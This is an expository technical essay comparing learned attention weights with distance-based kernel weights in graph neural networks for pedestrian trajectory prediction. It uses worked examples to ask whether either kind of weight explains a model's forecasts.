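# Attention weights and geometric kernels as explanations in graph neural networks for multi-agent interaction

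## How a graph network weights an agent's neighbours

A trajectory predictor is a model that forecasts where moving agents, such as pedestrians, vehicles or animals, will go next from where they have just been. Self-driving cars and delivery robots need these forecasts to avoid hitting people. Because people in a crowd steer around one another and often walk in groups, a good forecast for one person has to take the people nearby into account. Many predictors do this with a graph neural network, which works on a set of items and the links between them.

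A graph network gives each of an agent's neighbours a weight that sets how much that neighbour counts. Designers can train a scoring function to produce the weights, which is called attention, or calculate them with a geometric formula, such as one divided by the distance. Some researchers who use geometric formulas argue that attention lacks explainability and takes more computation to train. The objection about explainability includes several different objections.

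### Agents, edges and messages

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In an agent graph, the nodes are moving agents and the edges indicate who may influence whom. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, which might encode the agent's last few seconds of movement.

The network updates these features in rounds, called layers. In one layer, the network turns the features of each neighbour into a message (another list of numbers), multiplies the message by a neighbour weight, adds up the results and combines the sum with the agent's own features:

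$$h_i' = \phi\Big(h_i,\ \sum_{j \in N_i} w_{ij}\,\psi(h_j)\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the features of agent $i$, $N_i$ is its set of neighbours, $\psi$ is the message function, $\phi$ is the combining function, and $w_{ij}$ is the neighbour weight. The parameters of $\psi$ and $\phi$ are numbers that stay fixed after training, but the neighbour weights usually change whenever an agent moves. After two layers, a neighbour's neighbour can also affect the result.

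Pedestrians have no natural order, so shuffling the list of neighbours should not change the forecast. Summing over the neighbours meets this requirement. Veličković (2023), in *Everything is Connected*, a short survey of the field, starts from the same requirement and then sorts graph layers by what they attach to an edge: a fixed number, a number computed from the features of both nodes, or a whole message that depends on both nodes. Expressive power grows along that list, Veličković writes, "at the cost of interpretability, scalability, or learning stability". A later review, *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026), gives the same ordering and adds that the layers become harder to train and need more computation. General surveys of graph networks therefore give some support to the complaint against attention, but only as a rule of thumb.

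Fixed weights and attention are closer relatives than the dispute suggests. Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric Deep Learning*, point out that a fixed-weight layer is a special case of an attention layer: replace the trained scoring function with a look-up table that returns the fixed numbers. The two kinds of weight fill the same slot in the formula above. The rest of the network, its backbone, can stay exactly as it was, which is what makes a fair comparison possible at all. (A distance formula is a slightly awkward fit for the word "fixed", since its value changes with every step people take. What stays fixed is the formula.)

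### A scene with three neighbours

Suppose a pedestrian is walking east. Neighbour A is 1 metre ahead and neighbour B is 2 metres behind, both also walking east. Neighbour C is 4 metres ahead and walking west, straight towards the pedestrian. The table gives two sets of neighbour weights, one from inverse distance and one from attention scores invented for this example.

| Neighbour | Position | Walking | 1 / distance | Kernel weight | Invented score | Attention coefficient |
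|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 m ahead | east | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| B | 2 m behind | east | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| C | 4 m ahead | west | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 0.53 |

Each kernel weight is a neighbour's inverse distance divided by the sum of all the inverse distances, 1.75. The next paragraphs explain the formula for the attention coefficients.

The choice of weights changes what reaches the pedestrian's node. Suppose each message is a single number, +1 for a neighbour walking east and −1 for one walking west. With the kernel weights, the messages add up to about 0.71, a clear eastward signal that comes mostly from A. With the attention coefficients, they add up to about −0.06, because C's westward message almost exactly cancels the other two.

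### Attention coefficients

Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, introduced the form of graph attention that trajectory predictors later borrowed. The layer first multiplies every node's features by the same matrix of parameters, $\mathbf{W}$. For a pair of nodes it joins the two results end to end and multiplies this longer list by a vector of parameters, $\mathbf{a}$, which yields one number. A function called LeakyReLU then leaves the number alone if it is positive and shrinks it to a fifth of its size if it is negative. The outcome is the score:

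$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{a}^{T}[\mathbf{W}h_i \,\|\, \mathbf{W}h_j]\big)$$

where $\|$ stands for joining end to end. A score can have any size and either sign. To turn scores into shares, the layer applies the softmax function, which raises the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N_i} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

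The $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention coefficients. All of them are positive, and for each agent they sum to one. Last comes the weighted sum, followed by a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$:

$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N_i} \alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{W}h_j\Big)$$

In the scene, the scores 0.2, 1.0 and 1.5 become 1.22, 2.72 and 4.48 after exponentiation. Dividing each by their total, 8.42, gives weights of 0.15, 0.32 and 0.53. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave these weights unchanged, because only the differences between scores matter. The example is simplified in that it leaves out the pedestrian's own features. Veličković and colleagues count each node among its own neighbours, so in their layer those features would receive part of the total weight, and A, B and C would share the rest.

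They also run several copies of the calculation in parallel, called heads, each with its own $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{a}$, because they found that this steadies training. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end or, if it is the last layer of the network, averages them. Using several heads makes attention harder to interpret as an explanation, because each head produces its own coefficient for neighbour C. One head may put 0.53 on C while another puts 0.05, and the formula does not single out either value as the importance of C.

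The scores depend on the input features. *Social-BiGAT* (Kosaraju, Sadeghian and colleagues, 2019) uses graph attention to predict pedestrian movement. Its features come from an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, applied to each walker's own displacements. Every pedestrian in the scene connects to every other. On that description, the distance between two people is not itself an input to the score. If A and B had taken identical steps over the last few seconds, they would get identical coefficients, although one is in front of the pedestrian and the other behind. *STGAT* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2019) applies graph attention at each time step and adds another LSTM to follow how the interactions develop over time. *ART* (2026), a more recent pedestrian predictor, still uses graph attention to compute the edge weights, after first summarising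 each pair's relation across the observed time steps.

### Kernel weights

A kernel, in this setting, is a chosen function that takes the geometry of two agents and returns a number. With $x_i$ for the position of agent $i$, and its heading if the formula uses one, the general form is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{m_{ij}\,k(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_{l \in N_i} m_{il}\,k(x_i, x_l)}$$

The function $k$ is the kernel. The mask $m_{ij}$ is 0 for neighbours that some rule excludes, for instance because they are too far away or out of view, and 1 for the rest. Dividing by the total makes the kernel weights sum to one, as softmax does for attention weights.

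*Social-STGCNN* (Mohamed, Elhoseiny and colleagues, 2020), the model behind much of this line of work, uses inverse distance, $k = 1/\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert$. It sets the value to zero for two pedestrians at exactly the same spot, on the assumption that they can be treated as one person. Mohamed and colleagues describe the kernel as "a prior knowledge about the social relations between pedestrians". That is a fair description, and it means the knowledge is the designer's, so another designer might choose a different kernel. An exponential kernel, $\exp(-\text{distance})$, would give A, B and C weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, leaving the oncoming walker with almost no weight. Plain distance would give 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57, the inverse-distance weights in reverse order. Mohamed and colleagues tried both kinds of kernel and kept inverse distance because it gave the lowest forecast errors.

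Their normalisation is also less simple than division by a total. They add a self-connection of 1 for each pedestrian, and then divide the kernel value for a pair by the square root of the product of the two pedestrians' totals:

$$\hat{w}_{ij} = \frac{k_{ij}}{\sqrt{d_i\,d_j}}, \qquad d_i = 1 + \sum_{l \neq i} k_{il}$$

If all four people in the scene stand on one east–west line, this gives the pedestrian's own features a weight of 0.36, A 0.37, B 0.21 and C 0.11. The order stays the same, but the weights now sum to 1.06, and A's weight depends on how crowded it is around A as well as on how near A is to the pedestrian. A reader can still check the weights with a calculator, but needs the positions of all four people rather than the three distances used in the simple version.

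Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado (2024), in *Geometric Graph Neural Network Modeling of Human Interactions in Crowded Environments*, build on Social-STGCNN. They choose each pedestrian's neighbours by field of view, direction of motion and distance, instead of using the complete graph that links everyone to everyone. The formula for their view rule compares the directions in which two people walk but ignores where the neighbour stands. In the scene, it keeps B, whom the pedestrian cannot see, and gives zero to C, who is walking straight at the pedestrian. Combined with inverse distance, the rule would give weights of 0.67 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. Someone who knew only the rule's name would probably have guessed the reverse for B and C. An open formula lets readers find such a mismatch, but only if they work through the formula instead of relying on its name.

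### The claim against attention

Honarvar and Diaz-Mercado argue that the attention mechanisms in STGAT and Social-BiGAT lack explainability and greatly increase training time and the number of parameters. The last two claims can be checked by timing runs and counting parameters. The claim about explainability is harder to assess, partly because developers of attention models have long advertised explainability as a strength.

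Veličković and colleagues wrote in 2017 that analysing the learned weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability". Two years later, Kosaraju and colleagues stated without qualification that higher edge weights in Social-BiGAT correspond to more important interactions. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) list interpretability among the achievements of *GContextFormer*, a predictor for vehicles at highway ramps, and credit it partly to how the model adjusts its attention to neighbouring vehicles.

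Researchers also criticize methods based on distance. Kosaraju and colleagues object to an earlier method that sorted neighbours by distance, because it builds in a human bias that need not always hold. For aircraft, *DA-STGCN* (2025) starts from a distance kernel and reworks it with attention, on the grounds that the kernel reflects only the distance between two aircraft and misses other associations between them. These objections concern what a kernel leaves out, so they could apply even to a perfectly explainable kernel.

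### Three questions inside "explain"

Take the attention coefficient of 0.53 on neighbour C. A person who asks for an explanation of it might want to know any of these:

- Why does the weight have this value?
- Does neighbour C change the model's forecast?
- Does neighbour C influence the real pedestrian?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticised papers for calling their models interpretable without defining the word, and found several distinct ideas behind it. Two of them bear on why a weight has its value: whether a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and whether each part of it, including the inputs, has an intuitive meaning. A neighbour weight is transparent if a person can recompute it and understand it from the scene. Inverse distance meets this standard: A gets 0.57 because A is nearest, and the arithmetic is one division. Attention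 does worse. A person can follow its few multiplications and exponentials, but the inputs are encodings from a recurrent network and the parameters have no plain meaning, so recomputing a weight of 0.53 doesn't explain why it isn't 0.2.

A transparent weight does not make the rest of the model transparent. The weight multiplies a message, and trained layers then process the sum. If those layers ignore most of what A's message contains, A can have the largest weight in the scene and almost no effect on the forecast. An explanation is faithful if it matches what drives the model's output. For neighbour weights, that means roughly that the neighbours with large weights should be the ones whose removal would change the forecast most. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language models that applies equally well here, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that readers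 should not trust a claim that a model is inherently interpretable unless it passes the same tests as any other explanation. Their example of a doubtful case was attention, but the argument also covers kernels. They also expect perfect faithfulness to remain unattainable and prefer to measure it by degrees. This seems right for a crowd, where a weight might be a good guide in one scene and a poor one in the next.

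A model can also rely heavily on something that has no influence on the real pedestrian. Lipton retells a medical case in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. A faithful explanation would have reported that association, but asthma doesn't protect anyone from pneumonia. The patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment. A trajectory predictor can make the same mistake by treating a neighbour who merely shares the pedestrian's destination as if that neighbour were influencing the pedestrian's path.

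*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) tests this distinction experimentally. It compares two versions of Shapley values, a standard method for computing attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to an output. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. One version gave no credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, while the other gave it some because it is correlated with the inputs the model did use. Chen and colleagues consider neither result wrong. A loan applicant who wants to change a bank's decision needs to know what the bank's model uses, and in their test on loan data, following the version that credits only the model's inputs lowered the predicted risk of default much faster.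 In a simulated search for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a response to a drug, the version that also credits correlated features found more of the right genes.

The same choice arises with pedestrians. Two friends walking side by side have nearly the same past movements, so a predictor may rely on only one of them. A faithful attribution would then credit only that friend. A study of how people walk might well credit both, but it would need observations of people, which inspecting the model cannot provide.

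An explanation is plausible if it looks right to people, whether or not it is faithful. In a crowd, what looks right depends on the viewer's own idea of how pedestrians respond to each other, which is a guess about the last of the three questions. A drawing with a thick line from the pedestrian to oncoming C is plausible, and so is one with the thick line going to A, who is closest. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to assess this would not need the explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who believes the reasons shown beside a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

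In the notes published with the STGAT code, Huang and colleagues say that the default settings reproduce most of the paper's numerical results, but that a "reasonable attention visualization" may take longer training and some tuning. For one dataset, they suggest 600 passes through the training data and a particular learning rate. There's nothing improper in this advice, but it suggests that a model can forecast about as well as the paper reports while its attention maps look unreasonable. Someone who tunes a model until the maps look reasonable is selecting for plausibility. Kernels have a similar problem. Mohamed and colleagues objected to plain distance as a kernel because it goes against the intuition that closer people matter more. A kernel that a designer chose to fit that intuition will look right to anyone who shares it, so its appearance is very weak evidence that it is correct.

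### Average and final displacement error

Most comparisons between trajectory predictors rest on accuracy, and two measures dominate. Average displacement error (ADE) is the distance between the predicted and the true position, averaged over all agents and all time steps of the forecast. Final displacement error (FDE) is the same distance at the last time step only, averaged over agents:

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{N\,T}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t^{\,n} - p_t^{\,n}\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lVert \hat{p}_T^{\,n} - p_T^{\,n}\rVert$$

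with $N$ agents, $T$ predicted time steps, $p$ for true positions and $\hat{p}$ for predicted ones. If a forecast for one person misses by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 metres at three successive steps, its ADE is 0.5 metres and its FDE 0.9. Lower is better for both. Neighbour weights enter these measures only through the forecast, so a model that favours A and a model that favours C can tie.

Mohamed and colleagues follow a common set-up on ETH and UCY, two collections of recorded pedestrian movements. The model receives 3.2 seconds of movement (8 frames) and forecasts the next 4.8 seconds (12 frames). Social-STGCNN outputs a probability distribution rather than a single path, so they draw 20 sample paths from it and score only the one closest to the path the person took. This scoring favours a model that spreads its samples widely over one that predicts a single path, and other papers label such scores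 minADE and minFDE to distinguish them. *A Comparative Study of Graph Neural Network Layer Selection for Interaction Modelling* (2026), which compares graph layers in a driving predictor, has this problem because its own model produces one trajectory per vehicle, while one of the published results it compares against is a best-of-several score.

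## What the equations show about attention and kernel weights

Some facts about neighbour weights follow from the formulas alone, so they hold for every trained model. One of them undermines a common way of reading attention, which is to draw the coefficients as lines between pedestrians and assume the thickest line from each person leads to whoever matters most to them. In the original form of graph attention, if the graph links everyone, almost everyone's thickest line within a head leads to the same person.

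### One ranking for everyone

Call the agent whose features a layer is updating the receiver. In the original score, multiplying the joined list of features by $\mathbf{a}$ all at once gives the same number as multiplying the receiver's half and the neighbour's half separately and adding the results. So cut $\mathbf{a}$ into a half $\mathbf{a}_1$ for the receiver and a half $\mathbf{a}_2$ for the neighbour:

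$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(r_i + s_j), \qquad r_i = \mathbf{a}_1^{T}\mathbf{W}h_i, \quad s_j = \mathbf{a}_2^{T}\mathbf{W}h_j$$

The number $r_i$ depends only on the receiver, and $s_j$ only on the neighbour. For a given receiver, $r_i$ is the same for every neighbour, so adding it to each $s_j$ doesn't change their order. LeakyReLU and the exponential preserve that order because a larger input always gives a larger output, and so does division by a common total. The neighbours' coefficients are therefore in the same order as their $s_j$, whatever the receiver.

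Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021) proved this in *How Attentive Are Graph Attention Networks?* and named it static attention. The receiver's features can change how much the coefficients differ, but not their ranking. With the invented scores from the scene with three neighbours, $s_A = 0.2$, $s_B = 1.0$ and $s_C = 1.5$, a receiver with $r_i = 0$ gets the coefficients 0.15, 0.32 and 0.53, as before. A receiver with $r_i = 3$ gets the same coefficients, because adding 3 to every score doesn't change the softmax. With $r_i = -3$, all three sums are negative, so LeakyReLU shrinks them to a fifth of their size and the coefficients flatten to 0.29, 0.34 and 0.37.

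For example, suppose P and Q are about to collide at the west end of a square, R and S are about to collide at the east end, and the graph links all four. In a sensible map, each person's thickest line would go to the person they are about to hit. But P's thickest line goes to Q only if $s_Q > s_S$, and R's goes to S only if $s_S > s_Q$. No choice of parameters satisfies both conditions, so a single head gets at least one of the pairs wrong.

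Brody and colleagues list the pedestrian predictor Social-BiGAT, whose graph links everyone, among the many models that adopted the original design. So if C has the thickest line from one pedestrian, C has the thickest line from all the others too, in that head and at that moment. The line shows that C's features get a high score, but it doesn't show anything specific to C and this pedestrian. Someone looking at one person's map could easily miss this, but it would be obvious with everyone's maps side by side.

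The result holds for each head separately, but different heads can have different rankings, so an average over heads may favour different neighbours for different receivers. In a sparser graph, P might not be linked to R or S, and the shared ranking would then do no harm. The derivation assumes that the score uses only the two agents' own features. If a model also feeds the pair's relative position into the score, it adds a term that belongs to neither $r_i$ nor $s_j$, and the argument no longer applies.

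A shared ranking is sometimes right. If a cyclist rides fast through a crowd, everyone should probably attend to the cyclist. Brody and colleagues suggest choosing between the two kinds of attention based on whether a problem has such globally influential nodes. They report that Veličković agreed that the original layer suited the small citation datasets of 2017, which may have had such nodes. Collision avoidance problems mostly lack them.

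### GATv2 changes the order of operations

The trouble comes from multiplying by $\mathbf{W}$ and then by $\mathbf{a}$ with nothing in between, because two linear steps in a row amount to one. Brody and colleagues repaired it by moving LeakyReLU between them, in a layer they call GATv2:

$$e_{ij} = \mathbf{a}^{T}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big)$$

LeakyReLU now acts on every entry of a list before $\mathbf{a}$ combines the entries into one score. Suppose that each person has a single feature, their position $x$ along a street, and that $\mathbf{W}$ produces two entries, $x_i - x_j$ and $x_j - x_i$. One of them is positive and stays as it is. The other is negative and shrinks to a fifth, so the two add up to $0.8\,|x_i - x_j|$. If both entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are $-1$, the score is

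$$e_{ij} = -0.8\,|x_i - x_j|$$

If P, Q, R and S stand at 0, 1, 20 and 21 metres, P's scores are −0.8 for Q, −16 for R and −16.8 for S. R's highest score, also −0.8, is for S. Each person's largest attention weight now goes to the person beside them. After softmax, the weights are proportional to $\exp(-0.8 \times \text{distance})$, an exponential distance kernel. GATv2 can therefore reproduce a kernel exactly in this case, while the original layer, given the same positions, cannot rank each person's neighbours by distance.

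Brody and colleagues proved more generally that, whichever neighbour is chosen for each node, some setting of GATv2's parameters gives that neighbour the highest coefficient. They call attention with this property "dynamic". They also built a test, DictionaryLookup, in which one row of nodes holds keys and values, a second row holds only keys, and the network has to find the matching value for each node in the second row. The original layer with one head failed to fit even the training examples at every size they tried. With eight heads, it fitted the training examples but did poorly on new ones. GATv2 with one head reached 100% accuracy on both, even with 100 keys. In a test with ten keys, the original layer put most of its attention on the eighth key for all ten nodes in the second row.

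The static result therefore applies to one very popular formula, not to attention in general. The attention in Transformers, which multiplies a list computed from the receiver by a list computed from the neighbour, can also be dynamic. Brody and colleagues proved this for linearly independent node features, meaning that no node's features are a weighted sum of the others'.

GATv2 makes receiver-specific rankings possible, but training is not guaranteed to produce them. GATv2 beat the original GAT layer on all 12 of Brody and colleagues' benchmarks, but on two datasets for predicting missing links, a network that weighted all neighbours equally beat both GATv2 and the original. Experiments are needed to determine whether GATv2's coefficients are also more faithful.

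### Features too noisy to tell neighbours apart

Even a dynamic scoring function can use only the information in its inputs. *Graph Attention Retrospective* (Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues, 2022) works out what this implies for a random graph with adjustable noise.

A coin flip assigns each of $n$ nodes to one of two classes. Node features are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, around a mean of $\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other. Two nodes in the same class are linked with probability $p$, and two nodes in different classes with probability $q$. The network's task is to recover the classes. If links within a class are more common than links between classes, an attention layer should give the links within a class large coefficients and the rest small ones, so that each node averages mainly over its own class.

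Fountoulakis and colleagues call the problem easy when $\|\mu\|$, the distance from each mean to the midpoint between them, grows faster than $\sigma\sqrt{\log n}$. This threshold reflects the size of the largest of $n$ random errors, which is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, or 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 nodes. When the means are farther from the midpoint than that, practically no node lands on the wrong side, and a two-layer scoring function separates the two kinds of link without error. Each useful neighbour then gets a coefficient of about one divided by the number of useful neighbours, and the others get coefficients near zero.

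The coefficients are cleanest, and give the map people hope to see, in a regime where classifying a node doesn't require its neighbours. In this regime, a simple linear rule also classifies every node perfectly from its own features, without any graph.

The original attention layer performs badly even here. Two nodes belong together if their features are both positive or both negative, so a neighbour with a positive feature should rank high for a receiver with a positive feature and low for a receiver with a negative one. Static attention cannot change the ranking between receivers within a single head. In the simulations, the original layer's coefficients did not separate the two kinds of link, however far apart the means were.

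In the hard regime, $\|\mu\| = \kappa\sigma$, where $\kappa$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log n}$. For any scoring function whatever, Fountoulakis and colleagues proved that the share of between-class links that it misjudges is, with high probability, at least

$$2\,\big(1 - \Phi(\kappa)\big)^2$$

where $\Phi(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $\kappa$. That comes to about 5% at $\kappa = 1$ and 19% at $\kappa = 0.5$. The proof works by computing how often the best possible classifier of links would go wrong, so a cleverer attention formula cannot escape the bound, and neither can longer training.

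They also proved that, if $\kappa$ stays below a constant, the original layer's coefficients become nearly uniform. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The noise is at least comparable to the difference between the classes, so a score mostly reflects noise.
2. The noise and the layer's parameters are bounded in size, so most scores lie within a fixed range, and so do their exponentials.
3. The total over all neighbours is therefore roughly proportional to the number of neighbours, $|N_i|$.
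4. Dividing one exponential by that total gives something of the order of $1/|N_i|$.

For almost every node, this holds for at least nine tenths of the neighbours in each class. Coefficients can count as "nearly uniform" under the theorem even if one is two or three times another. In simulations with 1,000 nodes, though, the coefficients clustered around the uniform value. Larger parameters could spread the coefficients out, but the bound on misjudged links would still apply, and some of the thick lines would reflect noise.

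Attention weights that follow noise in the features can reduce accuracy, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial*, using the same kind of random graph. Their scoring function gives a link the score $t$ if the two features have the same sign and $-t$ if they don't, so $t = 0$ means equal weights. Raising $t$ helps when the features are clean and the links are misleading, but hurts when the links are informative and the features are noisy. Equal weights let the errors of many neighbours cancel. With $t$ above zero, a receiver whose feature has the wrong sign because of noise gives extra weight to neighbours with that same sign, and this part of the error doesn't cancel however many neighbours there are. In simulations with 3,000 nodes, accuracy fell steadily as $t$ rose.

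Ma and colleagues found that a deeper network can avoid this problem by averaging with equal weights until the features are clean enough, then applying attention. Their four-layer version, with $t$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 5, was the most accurate of the three networks they compared, especially when the features were weak. They also proved that a network of this kind can classify every node correctly from far weaker features than a single attention layer needs. However, the added depth makes the map harder to interpret. The sharp coefficients are in the last layer, where C's features are already blended with those of the people around C, so a thick line to C may reflect those people as much as C.

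It is debatable how much of this carries over to crowds. The theorems describe very large graphs where a node has more than $\log^2 n$ neighbours on average, or about 48 for 1,000 nodes, and Fountoulakis and colleagues list the two classes and the normally distributed features as limitations. A pavement scene may have ten people, and a forecast is not a class label. These differences are reasons not to apply the thresholds to pedestrians. Even without the thresholds, a scoring function that uses only people's features cannot separate those who matter from those who don't if their features look alike.

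### A weight is not a contribution

Even when the coefficients are sharp and specific to the receiver, they don't measure how much each neighbour adds to the sum, because the layer multiplies each coefficient by a message, and messages differ in size. If one neighbour has a weight of 0.6 and a message of size 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a message of size 2, their contributions are 0.06 and 0.4, so the second neighbour contributes almost seven times as much with a third of the weight.

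Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much this matters in BERT, a 2018 language model. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts very large attention weights on the marker that separates two passages of text, which carries little meaning. When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it scales, most of the marker's apparent importance disappeared. Weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for that marker, meaning that larger weights tended to multiply shorter vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also discounts common words through the lengths of their vectors and hardly at all through the weights. In the attention head where lengths varied most, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

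The formula used for BERT also applies to graph attention, which multiplies a coefficient by a transformed feature vector, $\mathbf{W}h_j$, although the numbers measured on BERT come from text and don't transfer to crowds. Anyone who can export the coefficients can also export the norm of $\alpha_{ij}\mathbf{W}h_j$ with little extra effort, and this norm is a better guide than the coefficient alone to what each neighbor adds to the sum.

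It is still imperfect, because contributions can cancel. If one neighbour contributes +0.4 and another −0.4, both look important, but removing both would leave the sum unchanged. Removing only one would change it by 0.4, so each neighbour's importance depends on whether the other is also removed.

Normalisation also makes a neighbour's measured effect depend on how the neighbour is removed. In the scene with three neighbours, the attention-weighted sum was about −0.06. Deleting C's message without changing the other weights raises the sum to 0.47. Removing C from the graph raises it to 1, because softmax redistributes C's weight between A and B. The effect of C is therefore 0.53 by the first method and 1.06 by the second.

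### What the weights are shares of

Attention coefficients add up to one over an agent's neighbours, so a coefficient of 0.53 gives a neighbour 53% of the weight in that sum. It does not measure the neighbour's share of the total influence, because the combining function $\phi$ in the general formula for a layer also receives the agent's own features $h_i$ directly. If a trained network forecasts mostly from the agent's own past path, the neighbours' weights hardly affect the result, even though they still add up to one.

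Things are more transparent if the graph has self-loops, links from each agent to itself, because the agent's own features then get a visible share. Veličković and colleagues included them. Without self-loops, a pedestrian with a single neighbour always gives that neighbour a weight of 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\exp(e_{ij})} = 1$$

The score cancels, so the map would have the same thick line whether the score was −50 or +50, and whether the neighbour was about to collide with the pedestrian or standing still at the far end of the square.

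Softmax also never returns exactly zero. This is a problem for *SGCN* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a pedestrian predictor that deletes unnecessary links by setting their scores to zero. Since $e^0 = 1$, softmax turns scores of 0, 0 and 2 into weights of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so the two deleted neighbours still contribute to the sum. *SGCN* instead subtracts 1 from each exponential and squares the result before normalising, which gives weights of 0, 0 and 1. Leaving the deleted neighbours out of the softmax total would also give them zero weight.

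With self-loops, the layer could in principle ignore an agent's neighbours by giving nearly all the weight to the agent itself. Fountoulakis and colleagues proved that suitable parameters exist for their two-layer scoring function, and that the output then classifies nodes as well as the best rule that uses only a node's own features. Training may not find such parameters. Mustafa and Burkholz (2024), in *GATE*, tested GATv2 on a task where each node's features contained its label and the labels were random, so a neighbour's features gave no information about the node's label. A one-layer network classified 99.8% of test nodes correctly, but accuracy fell to 52.8% with two layers and 32.1% with five, because the networks kept mixing in the neighbours' features.

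Mustafa and Burkholz trace the failure to the way training changes the parameters. Switching off a neighbour requires large attention parameters, but in a network with several layers, the sizes of the parameters in adjacent layers constrain each other during training. Also, an adjustment that lowers $j$'s weight relative to $i$'s own at node $i$ tends to raise $i$'s weight relative to $j$'s own at node $j$. When they gave the self-loop a separate attention vector, accuracy was 99.9% with both two and five layers. A sizeable coefficient on a neighbour therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the neighbour was useful, because training may have failed to remove it.

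### Applying the same arguments to kernels

The first argument favours kernel weights. Distance is defined for each pair of people, so P's nearest neighbour can be Q while R's is S, and this requires no learned parameters.

Inverse distance assigns the same weight in both directions, even when influence runs only one way. Shi and colleagues describe such a case, in which one pedestrian swerves around an oncoming walker who carries straight on. Dividing by each person's total weight can make the two weights differ, but the difference reflects how crowded it is around each person, not who gave way. Dynamic attention can represent the asymmetry if the model learns it in training.

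Noisy features harm a kernel less than they harm attention, because a kernel's weights depend on positions and not on the encoded features being weighted. Ma and colleagues compared attention with equal weights and did not study distance kernels, but their explanation seems to carry over: weights that don't depend on the errors in the messages can't favour messages with matching errors. A kernel still averages out less noise than equal weights do. If three messages have independent errors with variance $\sigma^2$, equal weights reduce the variance to $0.33\sigma^2$, while the inverse-distance weights 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 reduce it only to $0.43\sigma^2$.

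Fountoulakis and colleagues also analysed a scoring function that separates useful from useless links without error and without using the node features, which makes it close to a perfect kernel. This function reduces the amount of signal that the features need, so they recommend adding good information about links where it exists. But if the features are weak enough, the network still misclassifies some nodes, because even perfect weights can't make up for messages that carry too little information. How close distance comes to a perfect guide to who matters depends on how people behave.

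All the objections about contribution also apply to kernels. If A has a kernel weight of 0.57 and a message of size 0.1, while C has a weight of 0.14 and a message of size 2, C contributes about five times as much. Messages can cancel, and the agent's own path can bypass the kernel, just as with attention. A's weight also stays at 0.57 if a later layer multiplies the sum by −2, which makes A's eastward message push the forecast west, or by 0, which removes A's effect.

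A kernel also gives a lone neighbour a weight of 1 if its weights are normalised to sum to 1 and there are no self-loops. With normalised inverse-distance weights, neighbours at 1, 2 and 4 metres get 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, and neighbours at 10, 20 and 40 metres get the same weights because the factor of ten cancels. The weights therefore show which neighbours are nearer than others, but not whether any of them is near.

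### Symmetric normalisation and distance

Social-STGCNN's self-loop of 1 avoids the lone-neighbour problem, but its symmetric normalisation creates another, because the weight depends on the neighbour's total as well as the receiver's. When a pedestrian and a neighbour are 1 metre apart with nobody else around, $k_{ij} = 1$, each has a total of $1 + 1 = 2$, and the weight is $1/\sqrt{2 \times 2} = 0.5$. If three more people then stand half a metre from the neighbour, each adds 2 to the neighbour's total, which rises to 8. If a mask excludes those three from the pedestrian's neighbours, the pedestrian's total is still 2, and the weight drops to $1/\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 0.25$ even though neither the pedestrian nor the neighbour has moved.

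| People near the neighbour | Pedestrian's total | Neighbour's total | Symmetric weight | Divided by the pedestrian's total only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Three at 0.5 m, not linked to the pedestrian | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Three at 0.5 m, linked to everyone | 4.46 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The last row is closer to Social-STGCNN, which links everybody. In this row, one of the three stands directly behind the neighbour and the other two stand on either side. Dividing by the pedestrian's total alone also lowers the weight here, but this drop is easy to interpret because the pedestrian now has four neighbours to share the weight among. With the symmetric version, part of the drop comes from crowding around the neighbour.

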